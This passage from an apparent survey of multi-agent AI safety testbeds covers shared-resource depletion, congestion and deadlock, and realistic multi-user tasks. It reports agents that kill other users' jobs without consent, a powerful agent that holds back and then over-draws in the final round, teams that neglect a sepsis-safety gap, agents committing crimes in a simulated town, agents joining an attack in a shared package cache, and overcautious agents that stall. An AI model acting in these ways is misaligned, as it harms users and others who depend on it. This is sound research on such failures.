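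The share can also change with the stock. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, counts how often each agent takes more than an equal part of what the group can sustainably harvest at that moment, to separate a powerful agent's over-use from that of the others. In the delivery team, this share is a tenth of the current stock. When one agent takes 14 units, the share falls to 9.2 in round two, so the four agents that still take 10 also exceed it. A yes-or-no cost would then apply to all five. Recording the size of the excess preserves the difference between them. Over the first three rounds, the excess totals 15.2 units for the agent that took 14 and 3.2 for each of the others.

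Small choices in such a formula can hide the problem entirely. Piatti and colleagues' over-use measure compares each agent's catch with the limit for the whole group, which is 50 from a full stock. Five agents taking 12 each would take 60 together, but none would ever exceed the limit individually. For a first testbed, it is reasonable to set the budget on the stock threshold, which tracks the harm, and also log each agent's excess over the moving share.

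### When taking more pays

An agent's incentive to over-draw depends on how long it expects to need the store and on what the others do. Suppose the other four always take 10. An agent that takes 11 from a full store will find 98 units in the next round, and must then cut its own draw to 8 for the store to refill. For each extra unit it takes, it gives up two units one round later. An agent that plans ahead therefore gains nothing by over-drawing until the last round, when it can take the 60 units that the others leave. This raises its total over twelve rounds from 120 points to 170.

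The calculation changes if the others also take whatever they can get. If all five agents split whatever the store holds, a unit that one of them leaves behind becomes two units, and that agent's share of those is only two-fifths of a unit. Even an agent with perfect foresight therefore does better by taking the unit now. If they all reason this way, they empty the store in round one and get 20 points each, when they could have had 120.

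The harm falls most clearly on others if one agent leaves early. Suppose its shift ends after round three while the rest of the team keeps working. It can draw 10, 10 and then 60, for 80 points instead of 30, which leaves the others with nothing at the start of round four. The temptation to overdraw is large in this version, and making the agent more patient does not remove it.

### Pihlakas's gridworlds

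The nearest existing model for such a testbed is the multi-agent extension of AI Safety Gridworlds described in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas 2025, version 5). The suite has eight main environments and a basic warm-up, arranged in three stages. The first covers basic dynamics, such as avoiding danger and not eating too much. The second requires an agent to balance several goals, such as food, drink and gold. The third covers cooperation.

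Three of the environments are relevant to choosing a first hazard. In Danger Tiles, an unsafe-zone test, an agent collects food and loses points for injuries. In Food Sustainability, food tiles reappear in random places over time, but more slowly when few are left and not at all once none remain. No new tiles appear while an agent is eating. In Food Sharing, an agent earns a cooperation score each time it lets the other agent reach the food.

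Pihlakas ran two baseline agents that do no learning. One moves at random and the other follows handwritten rules for finding food and avoiding harm. These are their average scores per step in the latest version:

| Environment | Random agent | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|
| Danger Tiles | −1.15 | 19.89 |
| Food Sustainability | 9.04 | 0.64 |
| Food Sharing | −87.55 | 48.50 |

The random agent does better than the handwritten agent on Food Sustainability because it takes a while to find any food, and meanwhile the food spreads over the map. The handwritten agent goes straight for the food and has no rule for letting it regrow. Nine trained agents, from three standard learning algorithms, also did worse than random movement, with scores between 0.16 and 5.88. The agents trained with DQN, one of these algorithms, came close to the best possible score on Danger Tiles but scored about 2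 on Food Sustainability.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn to handle an unsafe zone and still fail to manage a renewable stock, so testing only for zones would miss that failure. A healthy food supply doesn't necessarily show restraint, since the random agent kept its supply healthy only because it was bad at eating.

The suite doesn't include a case like the delivery team's store. Food Sustainability covers one agent's effect on its surroundings, so no other agent goes hungry when the food runs out. Food Sharing has a second agent, but the food doesn't run out. A designer who wants to test restraint toward others would need to combine the two environments.

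### From commons research to GovSim

Economists studied shared resources decades before anyone tested AI agents on them. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces this research to Gordon's 1954 model of a fishery, in which open competition destroys the surplus that coordinated fishing would preserve. Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. Ostrom showed in 1990 that real communities often avoid the tragedy through monitoring and graduated penalties. In 1993, Turner argued that artificial agents sharing a limited resource could reproduce the same problem, and that researchers should study it in testbeds.

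In 2017, Pérolat and colleagues studied common-pool appropriation with reinforcement learning agents. Melting Pot, a multi-agent test suite from DeepMind released in 2021, includes similar harvesting tasks. Pihlakas notes that Melting Pot measures outcomes for a whole population, while the newer gridworlds also score each agent. GovSim based its approach to measurement on that of Pérolat and colleagues, who used several measures because no single number describes how a group is doing.

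GovSim puts five copies of a language model in charge of a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, as in the charging store. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently, and a group survives if it avoids this for twelve months. Two other scenarios, about grazing sheep and polluting a river, use the same arithmetic.

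Most of the fifteen models that Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024 never survived the full year. The best, GPT-4o, survived in 53.3 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo with 40 per cent. Several of the weaker models averaged a total gain of exactly 20 units per agent, which means each group took the entire stock in the first month. Adding a selfish newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents reduced survival to 33.3 per cent. Removing conversation between agents increased over-use by 22 per cent among the stronger models.

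Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, with three runs per setting, and confirmed that large models could sustain the fish stock. They also mixed a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, with a weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, and found that the stronger agents could lead the weaker ones to adopt similar behaviour. A group's survival therefore doesn't show that each member would limit its catch in a different group.

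### What newer models do with a shared stock

Later models often manage a simple shared resource well. In a transcript from *Theory of Scene* (2026), five agents that cannot communicate each take 10 tons from a full lake, exactly the sustainable amount. In Borah's game, four agents share a pool of 120 dollars that doubles each round. GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3 and two smaller models sustained the pool for twelve rounds in every run, and o4-mini did so in 40 per cent of runs.

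Under Borah's payoffs, however, an agent gives up fairly little by showing restraint. Each round, the agents also receive equal shares of whatever is left in the pool. An agent that takes another 3 dollars' worth gains 1 dollar but loses 75 cents of its own share, so it nets only 25 cents, while the other three lose 75 cents each. The group earns most by taking nothing. A team of idle agents would score highest on both safety and reward, so this setup is a poor guide to how agents behave when the task requires them to use the stock.

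Survival dropped sharply when Borah changed the order of play and let one agent move last with no limit on what it took. GPT-5 groups went from surviving every run to surviving none, lasting 3.8 rounds on average. GPT-4o groups still survived every run, and o3 groups survived 40 per cent. In the surviving runs that Borah plots for those two models, the powerful agent took little until the final round, then took a large share. The delivery team's arithmetic predicts this pattern for an agent that plans ahead and has no particular concern for the others.

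Preserving a shared resource is even harder when it is scarce. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave four agents a shared energy reserve and told each to keep its own electricity supply running. The agents could see the reserve's level but couldn't communicate, and didn't know when the run would end. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could regrow by at least that much each round. When it could regrow by at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, they effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They could have avoided this by switching off some flexible demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus.

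A stock can also be too scarce to test anything. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran eight models in a version of the fishery where each of five agents needs 7 units a round and drops out for good if it can't cover a shortfall from savings. A full lake regrows 50 units, well above the 35 the group needs. In that setting, 52.5 per cent of groups finished twelve rounds with nobody starving. The figure rose to 75 per cent when agents could write and vote on laws, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When Rehm let the lake shrink until it regrew only 28 units, no groups without laws got through all twelve rounds with nobody starving, and only 2.5 per cent of groups with laws did.

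The shrinking lake fails the test of avoidability because harvesting alone cannot feed five agents from it. A group has to save in advance, remove a member or let someone starve. Giving the agents a common treasury of 100 units raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and nearly all the successful groups kept all their members. Rehm's question about who should be sacrificed is interesting, but a first testbed should keep the stock large enough that every agent can do its work within the limit. Voting and leadership are also best left out at first, because they would partly account for the results. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports the best survival under policies that the group elected.

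### Lack of restraint or lack of foresight?

The most serious objection to this hazard is that agents may empty a stock because they don't understand what will happen. Zones and collisions cause harm immediately, but with depletion an agent has to predict how its own draw and everyone else's will affect the stock several rounds later. An agent learning from scratch has a similar difficulty because it gets more reward for two or three rounds before it experiences the consequences, which also depend on the other agents' choices.

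Piatti and colleagues favour this explanation for GovSim. They asked each model, outside the game, to choose a sustainable catch, and no model did so more than 30 per cent of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92 per cent of the variation between models in how long their groups survived. Reminding agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the limit extended survival by four months on average. The reminder gives agents the limit, which helps any that can't calculate it, but it also prompts them to consider what would happen if everyone behaved as they do, so either could explain the improvement.

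A lone agent can also mismanage a stock. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave two language models a text-only version of the sustainability task with no map and no other agents, so consideration for others could not have caused either model's mistakes. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed the regrowth. GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up and then took too little. In one run, it ended by cycling through catches of 2, 3 and 4 units from a full stock of 20, when it could have taken 5 every time.

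Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues offer the best evidence on newer models, because they calculated what selfish agents would do if each cared only about its own electricity supply. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the selfish agents preserve the reserve at every level of scarcity in the experiment. With γ = 0.90, which gives later rounds less weight, they drain it about as badly as the language models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse, which left the agents themselves worse off. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't claim that the models really discount the future this way. Limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve regrows and failure to coordinate could all have the same effect. More reasoning effort reduced the average shortfall for Gemini by more than three-quarters, but didn't help the other two models.

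The same calculation makes a group's success hard to interpret, because a full store doesn't prove restraint if a patient, selfish agent would preserve the stock anyway. Borah's powerful agents saved for eleven rounds and then took a large share, which suggests that capable models may preserve a stock for selfish reasons.

Short foresight can't explain everything, though. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four social dilemmas, games where each player does better by being selfish but all do worse if everyone is. In the three-player public goods game, each player gets 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 point if nobody does, but a single free-rider gets 2. The basic games last one round and have no stock, so there is no future to misjudge, yet the models chose the selfish option throughout. They cooperated more under changed rules, above all when players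 could sign contracts or hand their decision to a mediator.

But CoopEval has no declared harm and no limit for players to respect, and players score points by choosing the selfish option. The stock experiments are similar. Piatti and colleagues worded GovSim's instructions to avoid encouraging either cooperation or greed, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues never asked their agents to protect the reserve. These experiments show how agents treat a shared stock when nobody has set a limit, so they don't test whether agents would keep to one.

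A testbed can study that question by telling the agents the limit and letting them earn more points by breaking it. In the delivery team, the designer could state that the store must hold at least 90 units at the start of every round, including the one after an agent's shift ends. An agent about to leave can easily predict that drawing 60 units will break the rule, and it gains 50 points by drawing them. Over-drawing in the middle of a long episode is much harder to interpret and requires separate tests of whether the agent could predict the result.

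## Congestion as a hazard, and the view that it is only inefficiency

Congestion is the delay that agents impose on one another by using the same space or service at the same time. It does not deplete a road the way overuse can deplete a charging store, so the next agent can use the road at full speed once the traffic clears. In deadlock, the extreme form of congestion, agents block one another and none can make progress.

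The delivery team's base version has no congestion, because any number of agents can share a cell. To create some, the designer could add a wall across the grid with a single gap that lets one agent through per tick. If all four agents reach the gap together, they wait 0, 1, 2 and 3 ticks, so the team loses six ticks in total.

### Ten agents, two routes

A simpler case makes the arithmetic clearer. Ten agents each choose between a road and a bridge. The road always takes 10 steps, while the bridge takes as many steps as it has users. If x agents take the bridge, the ten trips together take

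T(x) = x · x + 10 · (10 − x) steps.

If everyone takes the bridge, the total is 100. If five do, it is 25 + 50 = 75. Nobody collides or enters a zone in either case, so a testbed with only those two labels would give both teams a perfect safety score.

If agents care only about their own trips, more than five will use the bridge. The table shows what happens when one more agent moves from the road to the bridge.

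| Already on the bridge | Total time | Steps the next agent saves by switching | Steps it adds to others' trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 79 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 75 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 79 | 2 | 7 |
| 9 | 91 | 0 | 9 |

Once five agents are on the bridge, each further switch delays the others by more steps in total than it saves the agent that switches. An agent still saves time by switching until nine are on the bridge. The last agent would then take 10 steps whether or not it switched, so switching would only delay the other nine.

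Game theorists call this a congestion game: players choose among shared resources, and the cost of each resource depends on how many players use it. The theory comes from Robert Rosenthal, who published it in 1973. As *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) recounts, Rosenthal defined a single quantity for the whole game, now called the Rosenthal potential, and used it to prove that there is always an arrangement in which no player gains by switching alone. For the two routes, the potential is

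Φ(x) = (1 + 2 + … + x) + 10 · (10 − x).

When one agent switches, Φ changes by the same amount as that agent's travel time, so selfish switches always lower Φ. They must eventually stop because the number of arrangements is finite. Φ reaches its minimum of 55 with nine or ten agents on the bridge, whereas total time is lowest with five. A designer can therefore work out, before training any agents, where selfish ones would end up.

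### When delay harms someone

A team that takes 100 steps instead of 75 can reasonably be called slow rather than unsafe. On this view, reward already measures congestion, and a separate cost would count the same lost steps twice. If the ten agents share a reward that falls with total time, they earn the most by putting five on the bridge, and no other agent gains by joining those five. With individual rewards, a sixth agent would save 4 steps by taking the bridge, but the time the others lose would still lower the team's total reward.

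This account works well for ten agents with equal claims, but less well if one of them is carrying urgent medicine. Suppose nine agents take the bridge, including the one with the medicine, which then needs 9 steps to cross. If the other nine take the road instead, the medicine crosses in one step. The total is 91 steps in both cases, so total time doesn't distinguish between two outcomes that are very different for the patient.

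Driverless cars have made this problem practical. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance does not lose earnings as a result. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, told developers to find a way to keep their vehicles from driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*). First responders in San Francisco raised similar concerns, and a city supervisor called for fines (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*).

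A designer could build urgency into the reward. If the team loses five points for each step the medicine takes and one for each step of any other trip, the best arrangement has three agents on the bridge, including the one with the medicine. But agents that give way under this rule are maximising their reward, so the test doesn't measure restraint. If the reward instead counts every trip equally, and a separate penalty applies when the medicine takes more than 3 steps, the team must accept a total of 79 steps rather than 75 to avoid the penalty. The team as a whole could save 4 steps by delaying the medicine, and this temptation makes congestion a usable safety test.

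Existing tests sometimes combine the two approaches. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a railway simulator called Flatland. It deducts 5 points for a deadlock, as many as a train earns for arriving, and also sets a safety rule that no train may ever be in deadlock. This is sensible if the aim is to prevent deadlock, but trains that avoid deadlock also avoid losing reward.

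### Turning delay into a label

Delay is a matter of degree, so the designer needs a threshold to turn it into a true-or-false label. California's new rule for robotaxis sets one at 30 minutes, and companies face penalties if their vehicles block first responders for longer (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). In the delivery team, the label might become true when a loaded agent has waited more than three ticks in a row.

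Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*, define deadlock as a persistent standstill at a bottleneck. One of their tests flags a robot when its average speed over the last few steps is below a limit and a neighbour is also slow and getting no closer to its target. Another flags a robot that has not reached its next waypoint within a set time. They use these tests to trigger a planner that resolves the deadlock, but a testbed could use the same conditions to label deadlocks.

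Such labels identify the stuck agent, which may not be the one causing the problem. A penalty based on them would apply equally to the robotaxi and the ambulance behind it. It would also miss an agent that blocks the way for three ticks, moves off for one and comes back, unless the designer logs total waiting time as well.

Adalat and colleagues solve the problem of blame with a rule for RWARE, a simulated warehouse where robots fetch requested shelves. Under their queue-yield rule, an unloaded robot must not stay in the cell that a robot carrying a requested shelf needs next. The label for robot i is true at a tick when all of the following hold:

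- robot i is carrying nothing;
- it is in the cell directly ahead of a robot in the queue that is carrying a requested shelf;
- it is still in that cell after all the robots have moved.

This rule does well on the five tests for a first hazard. Spectators can see the blocked robot, and code can compute the label from the robots' positions, directions and loads. The label also identifies the robot in the way. Robots have a temptation to block others, because they earn reward only for their own deliveries and lose nothing by blocking, while moving aside takes time they could spend fetching a shelf. The size of this temptation depends on the layout, so the designer would have to measure it.

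The rule's main weakness is that a robot cannot always avoid breaking it. RWARE robots can only drive forwards, and turning takes a whole action, so an empty robot that faces the wrong way may break the rule even if it takes the fastest way out. Whether it can leave in time can also depend on what the other robot does in the same tick, so no shield that controls each robot independently can enforce the rule. A grace period of two or three ticks would make the label fairer. The rule also does not cover two loaded robots that meet head-on and block each other indefinitely, because neither is empty.

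### Language models and the dining philosophers

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests whether language models with equal claims can sort out who goes first. It uses the dining philosophers, a classic computer science puzzle. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the fork on the left and holds on to it, nobody can eat.

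In DPBench, five copies of the same model play the philosophers. At each step a philosopher can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release its forks or wait. Once it has both forks, it eats, and the forks become available again. A run lasts at most 30 steps. The table gives the results when all five act at once and can't communicate, with 20 or 30 runs per model.

| Agents | Runs with deadlock | Meals per step, whole group |
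|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 13.3% | 0.303 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0.146 |

The results count against the view that performance already captures congestion. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 performed almost equally in meals served per step, but their deadlock rates ranged from 25 to 70 per cent.

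However, Hasan and BusiReddyGari's definition of deadlock is broad. A run counts as deadlocked if, at the end of any step, every fork is in someone's hand and nobody has two, even though a philosopher could still put a fork down. It also counts if time runs out before every philosopher has eaten a target number of meals, so a group could eat well overall and still count as deadlocked because one member fell short. A testbed should record temporary jams, permanent standstills and missed targets separately. The samples are also small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5.2 is wide, from 11 to 47 per cent, and overlaps the interval for random choices.

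Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept the model fixed and changed the rules around it. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most often:

| Change | Runs with deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.557 |
| Instruction to think about what neighbours will do | 5.0% | 0.585 |
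| Instruction to wait a turn or two sometimes before grabbing | 0% | 0.275 |
| Even-numbered philosophers grab right first, odd-numbered left | 0% | 0.733 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10.0% | 1.111 |

The problem was that the five identical agents tended to make the same choice at the same moment. Each successful change gave them a way to differ or made it less likely that they would all get stuck at once. Having the agents wait occasionally eliminated deadlock but produced well under half as many meals as the fixed grabbing order, so deadlock rates don't capture all of the delay either.

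DPBench tests coordination, but it doesn't show whether agents hold back when they would gain by blocking others. Under its standard instructions, the philosophers' goals are to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly, and no philosopher benefits from a deadlock. To test restraint, a designer could reward each philosopher for its own meals and give one of them an urgent claim to the forks.

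Taking turns did not always prevent deadlock. When the philosophers acted one at a time, they never deadlocked if they chose at random or were controlled by any of three of the five models, but with Claude Opus 4.5 they deadlocked in 60 per cent of runs. Claude spent about 36 per cent of its actions waiting, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini, and many runs timed out.

### When nobody collides and nobody arrives

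Avoiding collisions also often leads to excessive waiting. For example, two agents may meet in a corridor one cell wide, each needing to get past the other. They collide if both advance and never arrive if both stay put, so one has to give way for the other to pass.

Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Master-Mind*, trained agents on exactly this situation. Three existing methods, in which each agent makes its final choice independently, produced a workable pair of moves only about half the time. Simple probability explains why. If each agent advances with probability p, then

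- they collide with probability p²;
- both wait with probability (1 − p)²;
- exactly one advances with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than a half.

More caution reduces collisions but causes delay. Suppose two agents each move independently with probability p at every step, until at least one of them moves. With p = 0.5, they collide a third of the time and take an average of 1.3 steps. With p = 0.1, they collide only one time in 19 but take an average of 5.3 steps. With p = 0, they never collide because they never move. Vyaltsev and colleagues avoid this trade-off by letting agents exchange and revise their intentions before acting. After four rounds of revision, 94.8 per cent of the joint moves were workable, rising to 99.9 per cent after twelve.

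Penalties can make agents too cautious. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), two agents earned 100 points for reaching a target and lost 30 for hitting each other. Raising the collision penalty didn't guarantee that they would avoid collisions, and on two of the maps some agents gave up on reaching their targets.

Safety mechanisms can have the same effect. *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2019) introduced a "collision shield" that replaces any colliding move with standing still. Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search*, point out that this can turn a collision into a deadlock, because the same agents may propose the same moves again at the next step. Their own shield ranks agents by priority, so one can go ahead while another takes its second choice. *Map-Distribution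 Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) and several other recent projects use this approach. The problem also occurs outside grids. According to *FASTFUNNELS* (2026), many multi-robot systems slow down in narrow spaces because they deadlock while trying to stay safe.

Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured how much the choice of shield matters. They put two agents on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles and had each pick at random from the moves its shield allowed.

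| Shield | Runs with a collision | Runs in which both agents arrived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 27.3% |
| Cautious, often holds agents in place | 0% | 5.1% |
| Permissive, allows more of the safe moves | 0% | 92.9% |

Neither shield allowed any collisions, but with the cautious one, at least one agent failed to reach its target in about 95 per cent of runs. Adding a third agent cut arrivals to 0.9 per cent with the cautious shield and 53.3 per cent with the permissive one, still without any collisions.

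Measuring only the success rate can hide problems too. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) used a simulator that replaces colliding moves with waits. In a warehouse with 32 agents, every run succeeded whether the agents exchanged two rounds of messages per step or four. But the simulator prevented an average of 62 collisions per run with two rounds and 5 with four.

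A testbed should therefore report collisions, congestion and deliveries together. For the delivery team, it would record the number of collisions (including any that the simulator prevents), each agent's longest wait and the number of parcels delivered. If two agents waited for each other in a corridor for all 100 ticks, the testbed would report no collisions, a longest wait of 100 ticks for each agent and no deliveries.

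## The case for realistic tasks instead of simple hazards

Agents that do real work for people share codebases, calendars and budgets, act through software tools and message one another, often on behalf of users who want different things. Critics of simple hazards argue that harm in deployed teams comes through these channels, which a grid of coloured cells lacks, so an agent could avoid every unsafe zone on the grid and still delete another user's work.

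In 2020, "TanksWorld: A Multi-Agent Environment for AI Safety Research" argued that recent safety environments were relatively simple or focused narrowly on one issue. It called for environments that keep the essential features of complex applications, and focused on competing objectives, humans working with machines, and competition between groups of agents. However, the environment it proposed was still a game, a simulated tank battle, and was introduced before there were any results.

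Since then, agents with real tools have caused real incidents. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's agents met in a shared package cache, a store of downloaded software, during an evaluation with some safeguards deliberately relaxed. Most of the agents active there took part in an attack. A designer listing hazards in advance would probably not have thought of a package cache.

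### One agent for everyone, or one each

The most detailed case for realistic tasks comes from Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*. They criticise earlier tests of cooperation, including GovSim and DPBench, for scoring a game payoff rather than a result that matters to a user. In their own 77 scenarios, several users compete for one shared resource. The scenarios belong to four environments:

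- Compute budget: 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight allowance of tokens, the units in which language models process text.
- Merge queue: four programmers each want a fix added to a shared codebase before a release, but there is too little testing capacity for all four.
- Clinic: urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, so booking one displaces another patient.
- Personal assistant: 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order, restaurant reservation or trip, and one of them makes a special request.

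Paliskara and colleagues compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with a team of agents, one per user, that can message one another. The team did worse in every environment.

| Environment | Scenarios | Measure of success | Opus 5: team vs coordinator | Sonnet 5: team vs coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | 25 | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% vs 64% | 12% vs 32% |
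| Merge queue | 3 | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 81% vs 92% | 78% vs 93% |
| Clinic | 24 | Urgent patient booked in time, displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% vs 84.3% | 65.3% vs 74.2% |
| Personal assistant | 25 | Special request honoured | About half as often | About half as often |

All the scenarios except the three merge queues make up a benchmark called MAMUBench.

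One of the compute scenarios shows how the harm arises. Four users have 92 jobs that start automatically and need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 tests will inform a decision on a product launch, while Rosa has told her agent that her work can wait until Friday. If nobody intervenes, the jobs use 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in just over five hours. All but two of them need about fifteen hours, so they stop roughly a third of the way through and produce nothing useful. The same budget could have covered all of Nadia's tests and half of another user's experiments, but only if somebody had stopped the other jobs early.

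Teams whose agents couldn't message each other came close to this outcome. Opus 5 teams achieved 7 per cent of the best possible value, and Sonnet 5 teams achieved 2 per cent. Messages helped, but as teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent with Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6-sol. Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own raised the two Claude models' scores at every team size, which fits Paliskara and colleagues' explanation that no agent had taken responsibility for deciding which jobs came first.

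Some agents that did act interfered with other users' work. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. A designer who looked only at the group's score would have missed the interference, and selecting agents by that score might have encouraged it.

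It is less clear that these agents were breaking a rule. Under the cluster policy in Nadia and Rosa's scenario, anyone can cancel any job, including someone else's, and the log records who did it. In one of the merge-queue scenarios, by contrast, agents have instructions to leave other users' test runs alone unless those users say otherwise. That scenario is a better test of restraint because the agents know the limit.

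Messages also caused problems. In the personal assistant environment, the special request had been sent to the agent placing the order in 94 to 99 per cent of the team episodes that ended in an order, but in only 47 to 67 per cent did that agent have the request in its context when it placed the order. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0 per cent) than with them (69.5 per cent), although they could still share patient notes. Nothing in the delivery team example corresponds to a message that its recipient reads too late.

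### Harm through inaction

Teams can also cause harm by leaving things undone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so it would have to treat at least 27. Each treatment costs $4,000 and each discharge costs $500, so the average would be at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

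Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

They attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Teams running Mythos Preview tested the finished program less often than single agents did, so they discovered less often that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to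 fix it.

That analysis is correlational and relies on a language model's reading of the transcripts, but an experiment supports its conclusion. Srinivasan and colleagues put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, and had the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Together, these changes reliably returned teams to the single-agent level on the sepsis task, while group chats and mutual review did not. The explanation is weaker for their second task, a news recommender that had to trade off misinformation against views, where the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

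These findings show a gap in the simple hazards. Labels for zones and collisions record only what agents do, so a team whose members all keep to their own rows would pass even if they ignored a problem that any of them could solve. A designer could test for this by adding a spill on a shared route that lowers the team's score by 1 for every tick it stays there and takes any one agent three ticks to clear. The test would show whether agents leave the work to each other, but it would not reproduce the division of labour in the sepsis task, where each programmer had a module to finish and nobody was assigned to check the whole.

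### Ten agents in a simulated town

Simulated societies go further by removing the fixed task. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) put ten agents in a virtual town for 15 days, with more than 120 tools, live news and a system for voting on laws. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. Akkil and colleagues argue that short, tidy tasks cannot reveal behaviour that builds up over weeks.

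Researchers ran five simulated worlds that differed only in the models behind the agents. All ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents survived and committed no recorded crimes. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents were all dead within four days, after committing about 180 crimes (Angelo, 2026, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*). The GPT-5-mini agents also all died, but with little violence.

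The fifth world, which mixed the models, is the most relevant to deployment. Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4 per cent of their actions there, compared with 4.6 per cent in their own world. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the agents around it. The evidence is thin for their further claim that well-behaved agents can pick up bad behaviour from others. Security Boulevard's *Researchers left AI agents alone in a virtual town* (2026) quotes the company behind the simulation as claiming that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when mixed with other models. In the published data, the two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, though the count does not include intimidation.

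Hyland-Wood and colleagues give reasons for caution about the whole experiment. The original code isn't public, so they rebuilt the town from its published prompts and logs and ran it many times with a different Grok model. Across three runs under identical rules, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per world, but say that repeated runs had the same broad outcomes.

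In two of the studies in the rebuilt town, one agent, Anchor, committed 86 and 90 per cent of the crimes. Its character profile, taken from the original, instructed it to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The original instructions also listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to gain influence, although they warned that violence was criminal. Reporting a crime had no effect. Agents that follow such instructions reveal little about how they would behave without them.

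However, the script can't explain the differences between the original worlds, since all five used the same profiles and the Claude world had no crimes. In the mixed world, Anchor committed only 3 of the 237 violations, while two other agents committed 216. The rebuilt town isn't neutral either, because Hyland-Wood and colleagues raised the rewards for crime until pilot runs produced at least ten crimes a day, and they were testing a safety protocol they had helped design.

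### What realism costs

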